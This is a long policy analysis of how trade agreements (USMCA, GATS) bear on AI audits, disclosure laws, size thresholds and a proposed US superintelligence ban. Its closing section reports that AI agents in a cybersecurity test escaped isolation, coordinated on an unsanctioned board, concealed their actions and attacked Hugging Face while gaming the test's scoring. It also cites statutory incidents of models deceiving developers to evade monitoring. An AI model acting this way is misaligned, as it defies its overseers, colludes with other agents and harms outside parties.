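In a chapter of Borchert and Winters (2021), *Addressing Impediments to Digital Trade*, Dorobantu, Ostmann and Hitrova describe a case from the car industry. In 2007 a Toyota kept accelerating while its driver tried to brake, and the passenger died in the crash. NASA engineers read the car's code and counted 7,134 violations of an industry coding standard. Two outside specialists later counted 81,514, and their testimony helped persuade a jury that the software was defective. A test drive would have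 revealed very few of these violations, though not all of them were dangerous faults. The difference between the two counts suggests that the value of a code review depends heavily on who does it.

Code reveals much less about what a model has learned, which is stored in the weights. An auditor who read only the code could confirm that the virus filter was always on, but not whether the model behind it had learned how to make a virus. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, a policy brief from Oxford (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024), therefore lists code as only one of several things that outside auditors may need. Others include the weights, the model's internal activity, its training data and the developer's own test results.

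| What the auditor asks for | What it could reveal | Does USMCA's source-code clause protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test records, minutes and interviews | Whether staff did the checks the company promised | No |
| A chance to question the finished model | How the model responds to those questions | Probably not |
| Model weights | What the model has learned, with further testing | Probably not |
| Code of a filter built into the product | When the filter turns itself off | Yes, if access is a condition of sale or use |
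| Code of a security program used only inside the company | Who can copy the weights | Probably not |

The Act does not say who decides what is "reasonably necessary". Since the developer chooses and pays the auditor, it could look for one that rarely asks for code. If the developer refused a reasonable request, the attorney general could argue in court that it had not had a proper audit.

### Would Canada be able to show a breach?

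Suppose a Canadian-owned company in Montreal meets both thresholds and sells a chatbot in Illinois. In 2029 its auditor gets conflicting results from the virus filter and asks to read the code. The company refuses, and the attorney general sues for a penalty. Canada then brings a USMCA complaint against the United States, which is responsible under international law for what its states do.

Canada could easily show that the software has a Canadian owner. It would not matter that a private auditor would read the code, because the clause bans governments from requiring access and does not specify whose access.

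It would be harder to prove that access is a condition of selling or using the software. The Act does not let Illinois take a chatbot off the market if its developer misses an audit. Even a $3 million penalty is less than 0.6% of the revenue of any company large enough to need an audit, so the Montreal company could pay it and keep selling.

Canada could reply that the law requires developers to comply and does not let them choose to pay a penalty instead. If every large developer that does business in Illinois must give auditors access to its code when they reasonably ask, access is in substance a condition of doing business there. Canada could also cite Section 18 of the Act, which from 2027 forbids large developers from operating a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement.

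But that statement's listed contents are matters such as the company's owners, offices and contact details, not its code. Section 18 may even help the United States, because it suggests that Illinois legislators knew how to impose a condition of doing business and chose not to for the audit. A panel would probably find no breach, though this is uncertain because no panel has decided how much pressure turns a duty into a "condition".

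Canada's case would be weaker still if the auditor had asked for the code of the security program that protects the weights on the company's computers in Montreal. The clause, in the International Trade Administration's text, concerns conditions on selling or using "that software" or products that contain it. The company does not sell its security program in Illinois, and the chatbot does not contain that program.

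### Is a yearly audit "specific"?

If the panel found that access was a condition, the United States would then rely on Article 19.16(2), which allows for a "specific" investigation, inspection or examination.

The United States would argue that every audit is specific, because it concerns one company, one year and a fixed set of duties. It could add that inspections and examinations are often routine, as when health officials inspect restaurants or supervisors examine banks without suspecting wrongdoing. If the drafters had wanted to limit access to cases of suspicion, they would have had little need for the words "inspection" and "examination".

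Canada would answer that the word "specific" must exclude something, most naturally a check that every large developer faces every year. According to Jones and colleagues, critics say American agreements allow access only case by case and leave no room for oversight before harm occurs.

Canada's own interpretation of the agreement, Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement Canadian Statement on Implementation* (2020), repeats the list of permitted purposes almost word for word, without defining "specific" or requiring suspicion. The statement does not bind a panel, and it does not help Canada argue for a narrow reading. It also notes that the three governments recognised in the preamble their right to protect public health and safety, which the United States could cite to support a broader reading.

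A panel could settle the argument by looking at the request for code rather than the audit as a whole. On this reading, an auditor who asks for one filter's code because its test results conflict is carrying out a specific examination, even if the audit is routine, but an auditor who asks for all of a company's code every January is not. A panel would probably adopt something like this reading, because it gives "specific" a meaning without ruling out regular inspections.

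### Is a private auditor a "regulatory body"?

The United States would have more trouble with this requirement. Under Article 19.16(2), a regulatory body or a court may demand the code, but the code must go "to the regulatory body". The Illinois auditor is a private firm that the developer hires. It cannot issue orders or fines, and it delivers its report to the developer. Accounting firms also do legally required audits and are not generally considered regulators.

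The best counterargument comes from Article 1.4 of USMCA. As Global Affairs Canada explains, a government must ensure that anyone to whom it delegates regulatory or administrative authority obeys the agreement, and is responsible if they don't. The United States could argue that a private body bound by a government's duties under the agreement should also be allowed to do what the agreement permits the government to do.

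That argument would be good if the auditor were a state-appointed inspector, but Illinois has not clearly delegated any authority to the auditor. The Act gives the auditor a right to see materials but leaves enforcement to the attorney general. A panel would probably decide that the auditor is not a regulatory body and that the allowance does not apply.

Oddly, a state agency could then obtain a copy of the filter's code for a specific investigation, but a private auditor could not read it in a locked room at the developer's office. Illinois could avoid this problem by letting its emergency management agency request code when an auditor cannot finish the audit without it. The agency could then appoint the auditor to read the code on its behalf.

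### Would the general exceptions protect the audit?

If the allowance failed, the United States would have to rely on the general exceptions. The exception for life and health fits an audit of a virus filter well. It fits less well when the danger is a cyberattack that costs a billion dollars but injures nobody, which the Act also covers.

Paragraph (c) of GATS Article XIV, on enforcing other laws, would cover both. The United States could name the duty to follow the published safety plan and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk as rules that the audit helps enforce. The Argentine tax case suggests that these rules can qualify even though they are in the same statute as the audit.

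The United States would then have to show how much the audit contributes. Without an audit, the public mostly has to trust a developer's claim that it follows its plan. Better evidence should be available by 2030, because auditors must report every material deviation they find. The United States would have a strong case if code had helped uncover several of them. If no auditor had ever needed code, Canada could fairly ask why Illinois must be able to require it.

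Canada would propose alternatives to the audit. Black-box testing, which means questioning the chatbot from outside, is a poor substitute for most of the audit because a chatbot's answers cannot show whether managers reviewed its safety tests. Test records and interviews would be better and would be enough to check many of the company's promises, but they would not settle a disagreement about what the filter's code does.

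Canada might also suggest that auditors read the code at the company's office without taking copies. The Act already lets developers require this and restrict note-taking, which would help the United States argue that the burden on the company is modest.

A rule making source code a last resort is a more serious proposal. Dorobantu, Ostmann and Hitrova note that American tax law has one, under which the authorities may request the source code of tax software only when they cannot otherwise reasonably check an item on a tax return. Canada could ask why AI companies deserve less protection than makers of tax software. The United States would answer that "reasonably necessary" already has much the same effect, and in this case the auditor did try testing first.

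Canada could point out that California and New York regulate large developers without annual audits. Under the Korean beef ruling, that suggests a milder measure may be available. The United States could reply that Illinois has chosen a higher level of protection than the other two states. That should normally be enough to answer the objection, though WTO rulings give little guidance on whose choice counts when the states of one country disagree.

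The chapeau raises a further difficulty. Section 17 of the Act lets developers comply by following a federal law that requires comparable audits and that the state agency has recognised as equivalent. The Act has no such option for foreign laws. Canadian companies can use the federal option too, so the rule does not discriminate openly. But if Canada required an equally strict audit, the Montreal company might have to pay for both, and Canada could cite the shrimp dispute, which the United States lost partly because it insisted on its own programme. Illinois could remove this objection by recognising equivalent foreign audits.

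The United States would probably win, most likely because Canada could not show that access to code was a condition of sale. If the case reached the general exceptions, the audit would have a good chance of qualifying as long as the auditor had tried other methods first.

Canada might not want to bring this case, because a ruling that read the clause broadly would make it harder for Canada to inspect the American models that most Canadians use. In a more likely dispute, Canada would copy the Illinois law and the United States would complain. The arguments would be much the same, but Canada would lose its best one if it required developers to pass the audit before releasing a model.

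### The 2026 argument over source-code secrecy

Senator Warren and Jan Schakowsky, a Democratic congresswoman from Illinois, argued in their July letter to USTR that the clause makes it harder to regulate AI companies proactively, because governments can demand code only during open investigations. The Monitor published a similar warning that the clause could impede AI regulation in all three countries.

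CCIA told USTR in November 2025 that USMCA's digital rules were "sufficiently flexible" and that there was no credible evidence that they would constrain reasonable American laws. ITIF also defends the clause, arguing that it protects trade secrets and leaves regulators enough room. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Negotiations* reports that nearly every major industry group urged USTR to preserve the whole digital trade chapter.

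The Illinois law, which came eight months after CCIA's comments, mostly supports CCIA on this point. Auditors can do nearly all their work without source code, and when they do need it, a panel would probably not find a breach. Warren and Schakowsky are right that the clause hinders routine code reviews before a product goes on sale. But regulators can already demand many other kinds of information about AI models, including safety plans, test results and incident reports.

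Industry has a weaker case that the clause is needed. According to Reuters, a trade association representing Apple and Amazon Web Services urged USTR to resist efforts "by China and others" to mandate disclosure, but China does not belong to USMCA. Jones and colleagues note that the governments known for forcing companies to disclose code have not signed treaties with source-code clauses. The clause could still deter a future Canadian or Mexican government from making such demands, but that benefit is modest.

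The AI annex that CCIA wants could affect audits more than the existing clause does. Its provision on model weights could keep auditors from examining the weights, which reveal more about a system's abilities than any other part. CCIA also wants governments to avoid "arbitrary numerical thresholds" of computing power that disadvantage particular suppliers. Canada could use such a rule to question Illinois's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although Illinois could reply that computing power is a rough but reasonable guide to what a model can do. CCIA also proposes that each country accept the results of assessments done in the others, which would help companies without weakening oversight. The Montreal company, for example, could avoid a second audit.

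### How to rewrite the clause

Jones and colleagues would prefer to replace source-code clauses with trade-secret rules. These would forbid only access, disclosure or use that is "contrary to honest commercial practices", and would expressly exempt regulation that addresses harms from AI. Companies could enforce their rights in court without waiting for their government to bring a case, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this protection depends on how well the other country's courts work.

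New Zealand has already stopped negotiating source-code clauses. The Waitangi Tribunal, which examines Māori claims against the government, had found that the CPTPP's clause did not adequately address Māori concerns about biased algorithms.

The brief recommends rewriting the clause if governments keep it. The United Kingdom's agreement with Ukraine is a useful starting point because it leaves out the word "specific" and lets a "designated conformity assessment body" obtain code. A yearly audit would be easier to defend under that text. But the agreement does not define these bodies, so it is unclear whether private auditors qualify.

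To fix this, the brief suggests covering any assessment carried out "by or on behalf of" a regulator or court. That would protect an auditor appointed by a state agency, but it might not protect the auditors in Illinois, because they work for the developer. A simpler fix would allow access for any independent audit the law requires, as long as the auditor keeps the code confidential.

The brief also proposes a broader exemption for AI regulation, modelled on the privacy provision in the EU's agreement with New Zealand. Like the Singapore agreement, that provision uses the words "deems appropriate". Similar wording for AI would almost certainly protect the Illinois audit, but it would also let a government demand code for nearly any purpose it connected with AI safety. An exemption limited to audits would solve the problem in Illinois and give companies more certainty.

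The wording matters now because the United Kingdom and the United States are negotiating a digital trade agreement. In October 2026 the Trade Justice Movement, a British coalition, published a report on the talks, *The Price of the Deal*. The report argues that source-code rules in recent American agreements make it significantly harder to require safety tests, independent audits or information about how AI systems work, according to a summary by the Australian campaign network AFTINET, *New analysis shows the UK-US Digital Trade Agreement puts Big Tech regulation*.

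This concern is overstated for safety tests and most information, which a company can provide without disclosing its source code. It is more reasonable for independent audits, because USMCA's allowance probably doesn't cover private auditors. The United States currently has no source-code clause it can use against the United Kingdom, so a new one would protect American developers' code from British demands for the first time. British negotiators could ask for the wording they agreed with Ukraine and add a sentence covering auditors whom the law requires developers to hire.

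## Safety disclosure and incident reporting in California, New York and Canada

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require AI developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, but do not require audits like those in Illinois. Canada is considering similar rules. Such duties rarely involve source code, so a government that objected to them would more likely complain that they single out its companies.

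### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has the same thresholds as the Illinois law. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning, has some duties, but the heaviest apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), New York originally combined the computing threshold with a threshold of $100 million in training costs.

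In California and New York, a large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, the kind of safety plan that auditors will check in Illinois. If it makes a material change to the plan, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. It must also send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

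When any frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. As in Illinois, developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they explain why, but must keep the full version for five years.

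Both laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It can be any of the following:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke this

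| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives normal reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
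| Must large developers file a statement before operating in the state? | No | Yes |

The public cannot use either state's freedom-of-information law to obtain incident reports. Officials will instead publish yearly summaries that do not identify the companies.

### Canada's consultation

Canada held a public consultation on AI transparency from 23 July to 23 September 2026. The Government of Canada (2026) asked for views on labelling AI-generated content, telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, publishing information about these systems, tracking serious incidents and monitoring AI agents.

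*Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026), a discussion paper from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), sets out options without choosing between them. Developers could mark images with visible labels or hidden watermarks, for example, but if labels are everywhere, people may ignore them or assume that anything unlabelled is real. Options for incidents include mandatory reports and a voluntary system like the one in aviation, which keeps reports confidential and protects those who make them from most liability. Companies could also disclose what an AI agent may do on a user's behalf and how humans supervise it. The paper describes work on activity logs and digital identities for agents as promising but immature.

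The consultation has not yet led to a law. Miller Thomson, a Canadian law firm, says the consultation could inform legislation, regulation or mandatory standards. When asked about frontier AI on 10 November, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, mentioned $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a planned digital regulator and a proposed international body for sharing incident reports. He did not mention a new disclosure law, according to Jäger (2026), in *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*.

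In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, Geist (2026) urged the government to make AI companies publish their safety and escalation policies, information about the works in their training data, and yearly figures on government demands for user data. Saskatchewan introduced a bill in November that would require people to disclose their use of AI in certain circumstances (Kervin, 2026, *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content*).

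### When disclosure reaches the source-code clause

Incident-reporting and safety-documentation requirements mostly don't conflict with USMCA's source-code clause, because the clause covers only demands for source code, or for the algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of sale or use. ICPA reports a public controversy over whether they conflict.

California's transparency report comes close to being such a condition, because a developer must publish it before or at release. But the list of languages and summary of risk tests it contains are not source code. An incident report doesn't require source code either. It needs only the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reason the incident qualifies for reporting and whether it involved internal use. If Canada copied these duties, the United States could not establish a breach of the clause, and Canada would not need an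 exception.

The difficult cases concern algorithms, which USMCA defines as sequences of steps. Suppose Canada required developers to explain how they stop chatbots from helping people make viruses. A company might write that one program looks for suspicious questions and a second model reviews doubtful ones. A panel would probably not treat this description as access to the algorithm in the code, because it only outlines the steps and a competitor could not rebuild the filter from it.

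If Canada instead demanded the exact order of the checks, the signals each one looks for and the score at which the filter refuses to answer, it would probably breach the trade rule even if nobody saw any code, because the disclosure would contain the steps that the code expresses.

The same distinction applies to hidden watermarks. Canada's voluntary code already recommends that developers provide a free tool to detect their watermarks, and Canada could make this a requirement. People could use the tool without learning how it works. The clause would cover a duty to publish the method for hiding and finding the watermark if access to the method were a condition of sale. Such a duty would also be a bad idea, because fraudsters could use the method to remove the watermarks.

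New York could trigger the clause by accident more simply, through its disclosure form. A large developer may not operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement that contains "all the information required by the office". The Act lists only details such as owners, addresses and contacts, but it also lets the office consider additional reporting requirements. If the office added source code to the form, access to the code would become a condition of using the software in New York. Canada could then complain on behalf of a Canadian-owned developer. The United States would probably need to rely on the general exceptions, because a form that every large developer must file is hardly a "specific" investigation.

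After an incident, however, the clause allows officials to ask for code as part of a specific investigation. If a chatbot helped someone attack a hospital, for example, they could ask for the code of the filter that failed. A government can therefore require reports from everyone and ask for code only when a report gives it a reason to.

### A Canadian law that catches only American companies

Suppose Canada adopts California's disclosure duties in 2028 but limits all of them to frontier developers with more than $500 million in worldwide revenue. Four companies qualify, all American. A Halifax company that trained its model with as much computing power and sells it to the same customers is exempt because it earned only $300 million. The United States complains of discrimination under USMCA.

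The United States could rely on the digital trade chapter's duty not to discriminate between "like" digital products, which clearly covers a downloadable AI program. A chatbot that runs on the company's own servers looks more like a service, so the United States would also rely on the agreement's services chapter.

For digital products, the United States could point to an exempt French developer instead of the Halifax company, because a footnote in the International Trade Administration's text of the chapter allows comparisons with products from countries outside USMCA.

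Products that compete for the same customers are usually considered alike. But in the asbestos case, the Appellate Body held that a health risk can make two competing products different. Canada could use that argument if its law covered only models able to help design a virus. It cannot do so here, because revenue is a characteristic of the company rather than its product, and the Halifax model may be just as dangerous as its American rivals.

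Canada's law does not mention nationality, but its threshold could still be found to treat American products less favourably, because WTO judges also look at whether a law worsens the conditions of competition for foreign products. Two older disputes over neutral-looking rules show how judges might apply this test.

In *Chile–Alcoholic Beverages* (1999), Chile taxed strong spirits more heavily than weaker ones, wherever they came from. About 75% of Chilean production fell into the lowest tax bracket, while about 95% of competing imports fell into the highest. The Appellate Body ruled against Chile, even though many Chilean drinks were also in the highest bracket. The GATT tax rule at issue has its own wording, but the United States could use the case's reasoning to argue that a neutral threshold is suspect if it puts nearly all foreign products on one side and nearly all domestic ones on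 the other.

Canada would prefer to rely on *Dominican Republic–Cigarettes* (2005). The Dominican Republic required importers and local producers to post the same bond, which cost importers more per cigarette because they sold fewer. The Appellate Body found no discrimination because the extra cost resulted from the importer's market share, not the cigarettes' origin. Canada could argue that the four American companies must report because they are large, and that hundreds of American start-ups are as exempt as the Halifax company.

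The Chilean case is closer to Canada's because everyone in the Dominican Republic had to post the bond, whereas Canada exempts the local competitor. The American start-ups would help Canada's defence more if they had many Canadian customers. But if the four large companies account for nearly all sales of American models in Canada, the law burdens most American products and no Canadian ones.

Canada might also argue that paperwork is too minor to affect competition, especially if the companies already publish the same documents in California. *Thailand–Cigarettes* (2011) suggests that a panel would not dismiss the complaint just because the burden was administrative. In that case, the Appellate Body found discrimination where sellers of imported cigarettes had to keep records and file forms but sellers of Thai cigarettes did not. The exemption explicitly depended on origin, so the case does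 not settle whether Canada's threshold discriminates.

A panel would probably find a breach of the rule on digital products. The services claim would be harder for the United States to win, because USMCA compares only suppliers "in like circumstances" and lets a panel consider, when deciding whether there is a breach, whether the law distinguishes between them for legitimate public welfare reasons. Canada could present its safety argument before it had to prove an exception, while the United States still had the burden of proof.

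### Would the general exceptions save the threshold?

Canada's best ground under the general exceptions is the protection of life and health.

Canada could show that disclosure is useful. If one company reports that its model learned to deceive the monitoring system, officials can warn other companies that use similar systems. Canada could also quote American legislators, who found in both the New York Act and AGORA's text of the California law that developers' voluntary disclosures had been inconsistent and that mandatory ones were needed.

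Canada would find it harder to justify the exemption, which saves the Halifax company money but doesn't make anyone safer. In the Thai case, the Appellate Body held that a government must prove that the less favourable treatment itself is necessary. On that approach, Canada would have to explain why, to protect life, it must require the four American companies to report dangerous incidents but exempt the Halifax company.

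As an alternative, the United States would propose requiring every frontier developer to report. California already requires this for incidents, because its revenue threshold applies only to the heavier duties. Canada could reply that full safety frameworks would be expensive for small companies, but companies that train frontier models can probably afford to write a report.

The United States might also propose voluntary, no-fault incident reporting, which Canada's own discussion paper suggests. Canada has a better answer to this proposal than to the first. ISED acknowledges that companies have a strong incentive to stay silent because a report can expose them to lawsuits. The aviation system reduces that incentive by limiting liability, but Canada could reasonably decide not to limit liability for an AI failure that kills people.

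Canada would have the most trouble with the chapeau. Since the Brazilian tyre dispute, governments have had to justify unequal treatment with a reason connected to the law's aim. Canada could argue that companies with more revenue usually have more users, so their failures reach more people. This is a good reason for regulating a chatbot that encourages self-harm, because the number of victims depends largely on how many people use it, but a poor one when the danger is a biological weapon, since a single user of the Halifax model could build one.

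Canada would therefore probably lose if it used revenue alone to decide who must report catastrophic risks. It could instead require every frontier developer to report incidents and publish a safety plan, and give small Canadian companies grants to cover the cost. USMCA's equal-treatment rule exempts subsidies, so a grant to the Halifax company would be much safer legally than an exemption.

### Revenue, computing power or capability

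If Canada replaced the revenue threshold with California's computing threshold, the Halifax company would have to report too, and the American case would lose its best comparison. A few large American companies might still bear most of the burden, but Canada could justify this by the nature of their products, since models trained with more computing power tend to have more abilities, including dangerous ones.

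| Threshold | Connection with the danger | Main weakness | Ease of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Weak, unless the harm grows with the number of users | Exempts a small company with a dangerous model | Hardest |
| Computing power used in training | Fairly strong | Becomes outdated as developers learn to do more with less | Easier |
| Tested capability | Direct | Companies may not know whether the law covers them until they have tested the model | Easiest, if the tests are reliable |

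A capability threshold matches the law's aim most closely. If Canada regulated only models that tests showed could help make a virus, it could argue both that safer models are not "like" the regulated ones and that any difference in treatment protects life. But if officials tested American models thoroughly and accepted the Halifax company's claims about its own models without testing them, the United States would have a strong complaint about how Canada applied the law.

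Computing power is a cruder measure than capability, but it is easier to check. A company can estimate it before training begins but can only guess what the finished model will be able to do. Under California's law, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the thresholds. It has to consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

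A similar yearly review would help Canada defend a computing threshold. If a model trained with a tenth of the computing power became as dangerous as the ones the law covers, an unchanged threshold would start to look arbitrary. The review would give Canada evidence that the threshold still matched the risk, provided that Canada acted on the results.

The most defensible law would require developers that use more than a certain amount of computing power to test their models, and would require full safety plans to be published only by those whose models showed dangerous abilities. Canada could still make small adjustments based on revenue, such as giving smaller companies an extra month to write their plans, but it should not let them delay reports of urgent incidents.

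A government can also avoid size thresholds by regulating an activity. ICPA describes a Mexican decree of 14 October 2026 that requires digital platforms to protect minors and to report within 30 days on the steps they have taken. The decree defines a platform by what it does, and gives social networks, video games and app stores as examples. This works for platforms, but a law that applied to everyone who trains an AI model would burden thousands of companies and students whose models pose no serious danger.

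Exemptions need the same care as thresholds. New York exempts accredited colleges in the state when they do AI research. California's law has no such exemption, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. Few universities can afford to train a model above the threshold, so New York's exemption may never matter. But if Canada exempted only Canadian universities, and one began selling its model, an American university with a competing product would have a much simpler complaint than the four large companies. Canada could avoid this by exempting academic research wherever it takes place.

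### Do size thresholds target American companies?

Technology companies already consider several Canadian laws discriminatory. CCIA wants the USMCA review to address Canada's rules on streaming services and on payments for news, according to ICPA. Its proposed AI annex would also limit thresholds based on computing power. The concern is understandable, because a Canadian legislator could burden American companies without naming them by choosing a threshold that no Canadian company reaches.

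Supporters of thresholds reply that the greatest risks come from the few companies that train the most capable models. The California legislature said it wanted to alert the public to dangers from "the very most advanced" systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. It chose these thresholds for a law that mainly binds companies in its own state, and New York adopted them too. Neither state had any reason to put American developers at a disadvantage, so it is difficult for the United States to call the same thresholds a disguised attack on American business.

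That reply is a better defence against a claim of discriminatory intent than against a claim of unequal effects. The $500 million threshold that separates large American companies from small ones in California could separate American companies from Canadian ones in Canada. The United States can establish a breach without proving that Canada meant to discriminate. The California legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and American lawyers could quote this against a Canadian law that exempted the Halifax company.

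Companies from outside the United States may also qualify. Chinese technology groups such as Alibaba earn far more than $500 million a year, so a Canadian law would cover them if they trained a model above the computing threshold and offered it in Canada. Covering them would weaken the claim that Canada was targeting Americans, but Canada would still be in breach because the United States could compare its companies with the exempt one in Halifax.

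## Bans, pauses and licences for the most capable models

A company that must publish a safety plan can still sell its model, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw some models altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. It is not law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a British bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI.

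### What the bill would prohibit

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The bill also covers systems that are not superintelligent. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six examples, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The list also includes getting around restrictions to hack into computers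 and, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

Models with these traits already exist, according to the sponsors, who said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the models that leading laboratories are developing now, and that seems right based on the wording it quotes.

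Finally, the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and Illinois. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it.

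Most frontier developers are American, so the most likely trade dispute would arise if another country copied the bill. Suppose Canada is choosing between copying it and passing a milder law that requires a licence. Under the milder law, a government laboratory would test each new frontier model with prompts for up to 60 days, without seeing its code. The laboratory would license any model that did not give working help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. Suppose also that a San Francisco company sells a chatbot to a million Canadians from servers in Oregon, and that the United States is ready to bring a complaint under USMCA on the company's behalf.

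### Would either law break a promise?

Article 15.5 of USMCA, in the chapter on cross-border services, forbids much the same limits on market access as the GATS does. The GATS rule applies only to sectors that a country has listed as open, while the USMCA rule applies to every service except where a country has listed a reservation. Canada's reservation is broad and essentially lets it restrict market access wherever its GATS commitments allow. To challenge a Canadian restriction under this article, the United States would therefore have to show that Canada had opened the relevant sector at the WTO.

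Canada did open computer services there, including data processing. It could object that its negotiators in the early 1990s had services such as payroll processing in mind, not chatbots. China made a similar argument in the dispute over films and publications, saying that its commitment on distributing sound recordings covered only physical products such as CDs. The Appellate Body held that such general terms can cover new things as technology changes, so the commitment included music sent over the internet. A panel would probably treat a general chatbot as data processing. It might hesitate over an AI doctor, which Canada could classify as a medical service.

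The gambling case established that a complete ban on a service counts as a quota of zero. Canada could reply that it was only setting a quality standard, because any chatbot without the forbidden traits could stay on the market. This argument is good when a developer could remove the trait, such as a willingness to explain how to make a virus. It is poor when the trait is the ability to automate research, because customers buy an AI research assistant for that ability and forbidding it would abolish the service.

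The pause is less likely to breach the promise. It stops companies from developing models in Canada, but the San Francisco company trains its models in the United States and could keep selling its existing chatbot to Canadians. The United States would have a much stronger case if the pause also kept new American models out of the Canadian market.

The licence would probably not breach the promise, because any company whose model passes the test can get one. Under the services chapter, licensing criteria should be objective and transparent, and officials should decide within a reasonable time. Canada would risk a breach if it issued only five licences or left applications unanswered for a year. It should also not require applicants to set up a Canadian company, because another article forbids governments from making a local office or subsidiary a condition of supplying a service across the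 border. A law modelled on the American bill's charters could easily include such a requirement.

Under the digital trade chapter, a ban on possessing certain models would restrict transfers of their weights into Canada. Canada could at least invoke the public policy exception in the data-flow clause. The footnote on cross-border transfers would not rule out that exception, because the ban would apply equally to a company that had trained the model in Montreal. Neither law would require companies to disclose source code. Both would apply to Canadian and American companies alike, and the bill's low computing threshold would probably also catch some smaller Canadian developers, which would weaken any claim of discrimination.

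An American company with a laboratory in Toronto might have to destroy a model that had cost it billions of dollars. The United States could then also complain under the investment chapter, where Canada could not use the general exceptions. In the International Trade Administration's text, Article 32.1 applies the GATS exceptions to the services and digital trade chapters but not to the investment chapter. Canada would have to argue that it had not expropriated the model. An annex to the investment chapter would help, because under it non-discriminatory rules that protect public welfare do not normally count as expropriation.

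### Which exception fits a ban

If the United States established a breach of the services chapter, Canada would turn to the general exceptions. Protecting human life is the natural defence for banning a system able to destroy humanity, because the danger is part of the definition. To defend the ban on systems that outperform people, Canada would also have to show why greater ability is itself dangerous, since a machine can be better than people at most tasks without hurting anyone.

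Canada could also invoke the public order exception. Sanders told reporters that advanced AI could endanger democratic institutions and the global financial system, and those are fundamental interests of society. If the panel applied the GATS footnote, the threat would have to be genuine and sufficiently serious.

Paragraph (c), on enforcing other laws, suits the licence better than the ban. The licence would help Canada enforce its criminal laws against hacking and making biological weapons. A ban on superintelligence is a new rule, and Canada would struggle to name an older law that the ban helps to enforce.

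### What the evidence shows so far

The panel would want evidence that the most capable models are dangerous and that Canada's law would reduce the danger. Research published in the second half of 2026 gives Canada much more evidence than it would have had a year earlier.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated independently the following month and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

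This is strong evidence for Canada because it concerns an actual break-in at another company, not a laboratory simulation. The United States would point out that the agents were taking a hacking test, so their task already involved hacking, and that nobody died. Axios reported that the agents were looking for answers to their assignment, while METR found that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. On either account, they were cheating on a test, not trying to overthrow humanity. The United States could also argue that the incident calls for better isolation, which a company can provide without giving up its model.

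Canada would next show how quickly models are improving. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) measures models' time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. On largely software tasks, METR found that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

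In a separate assessment in November, described by Reason, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because Anthropic was using AI in its own research. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. If each generation of AI builds a better one, years of progress could happen in months.

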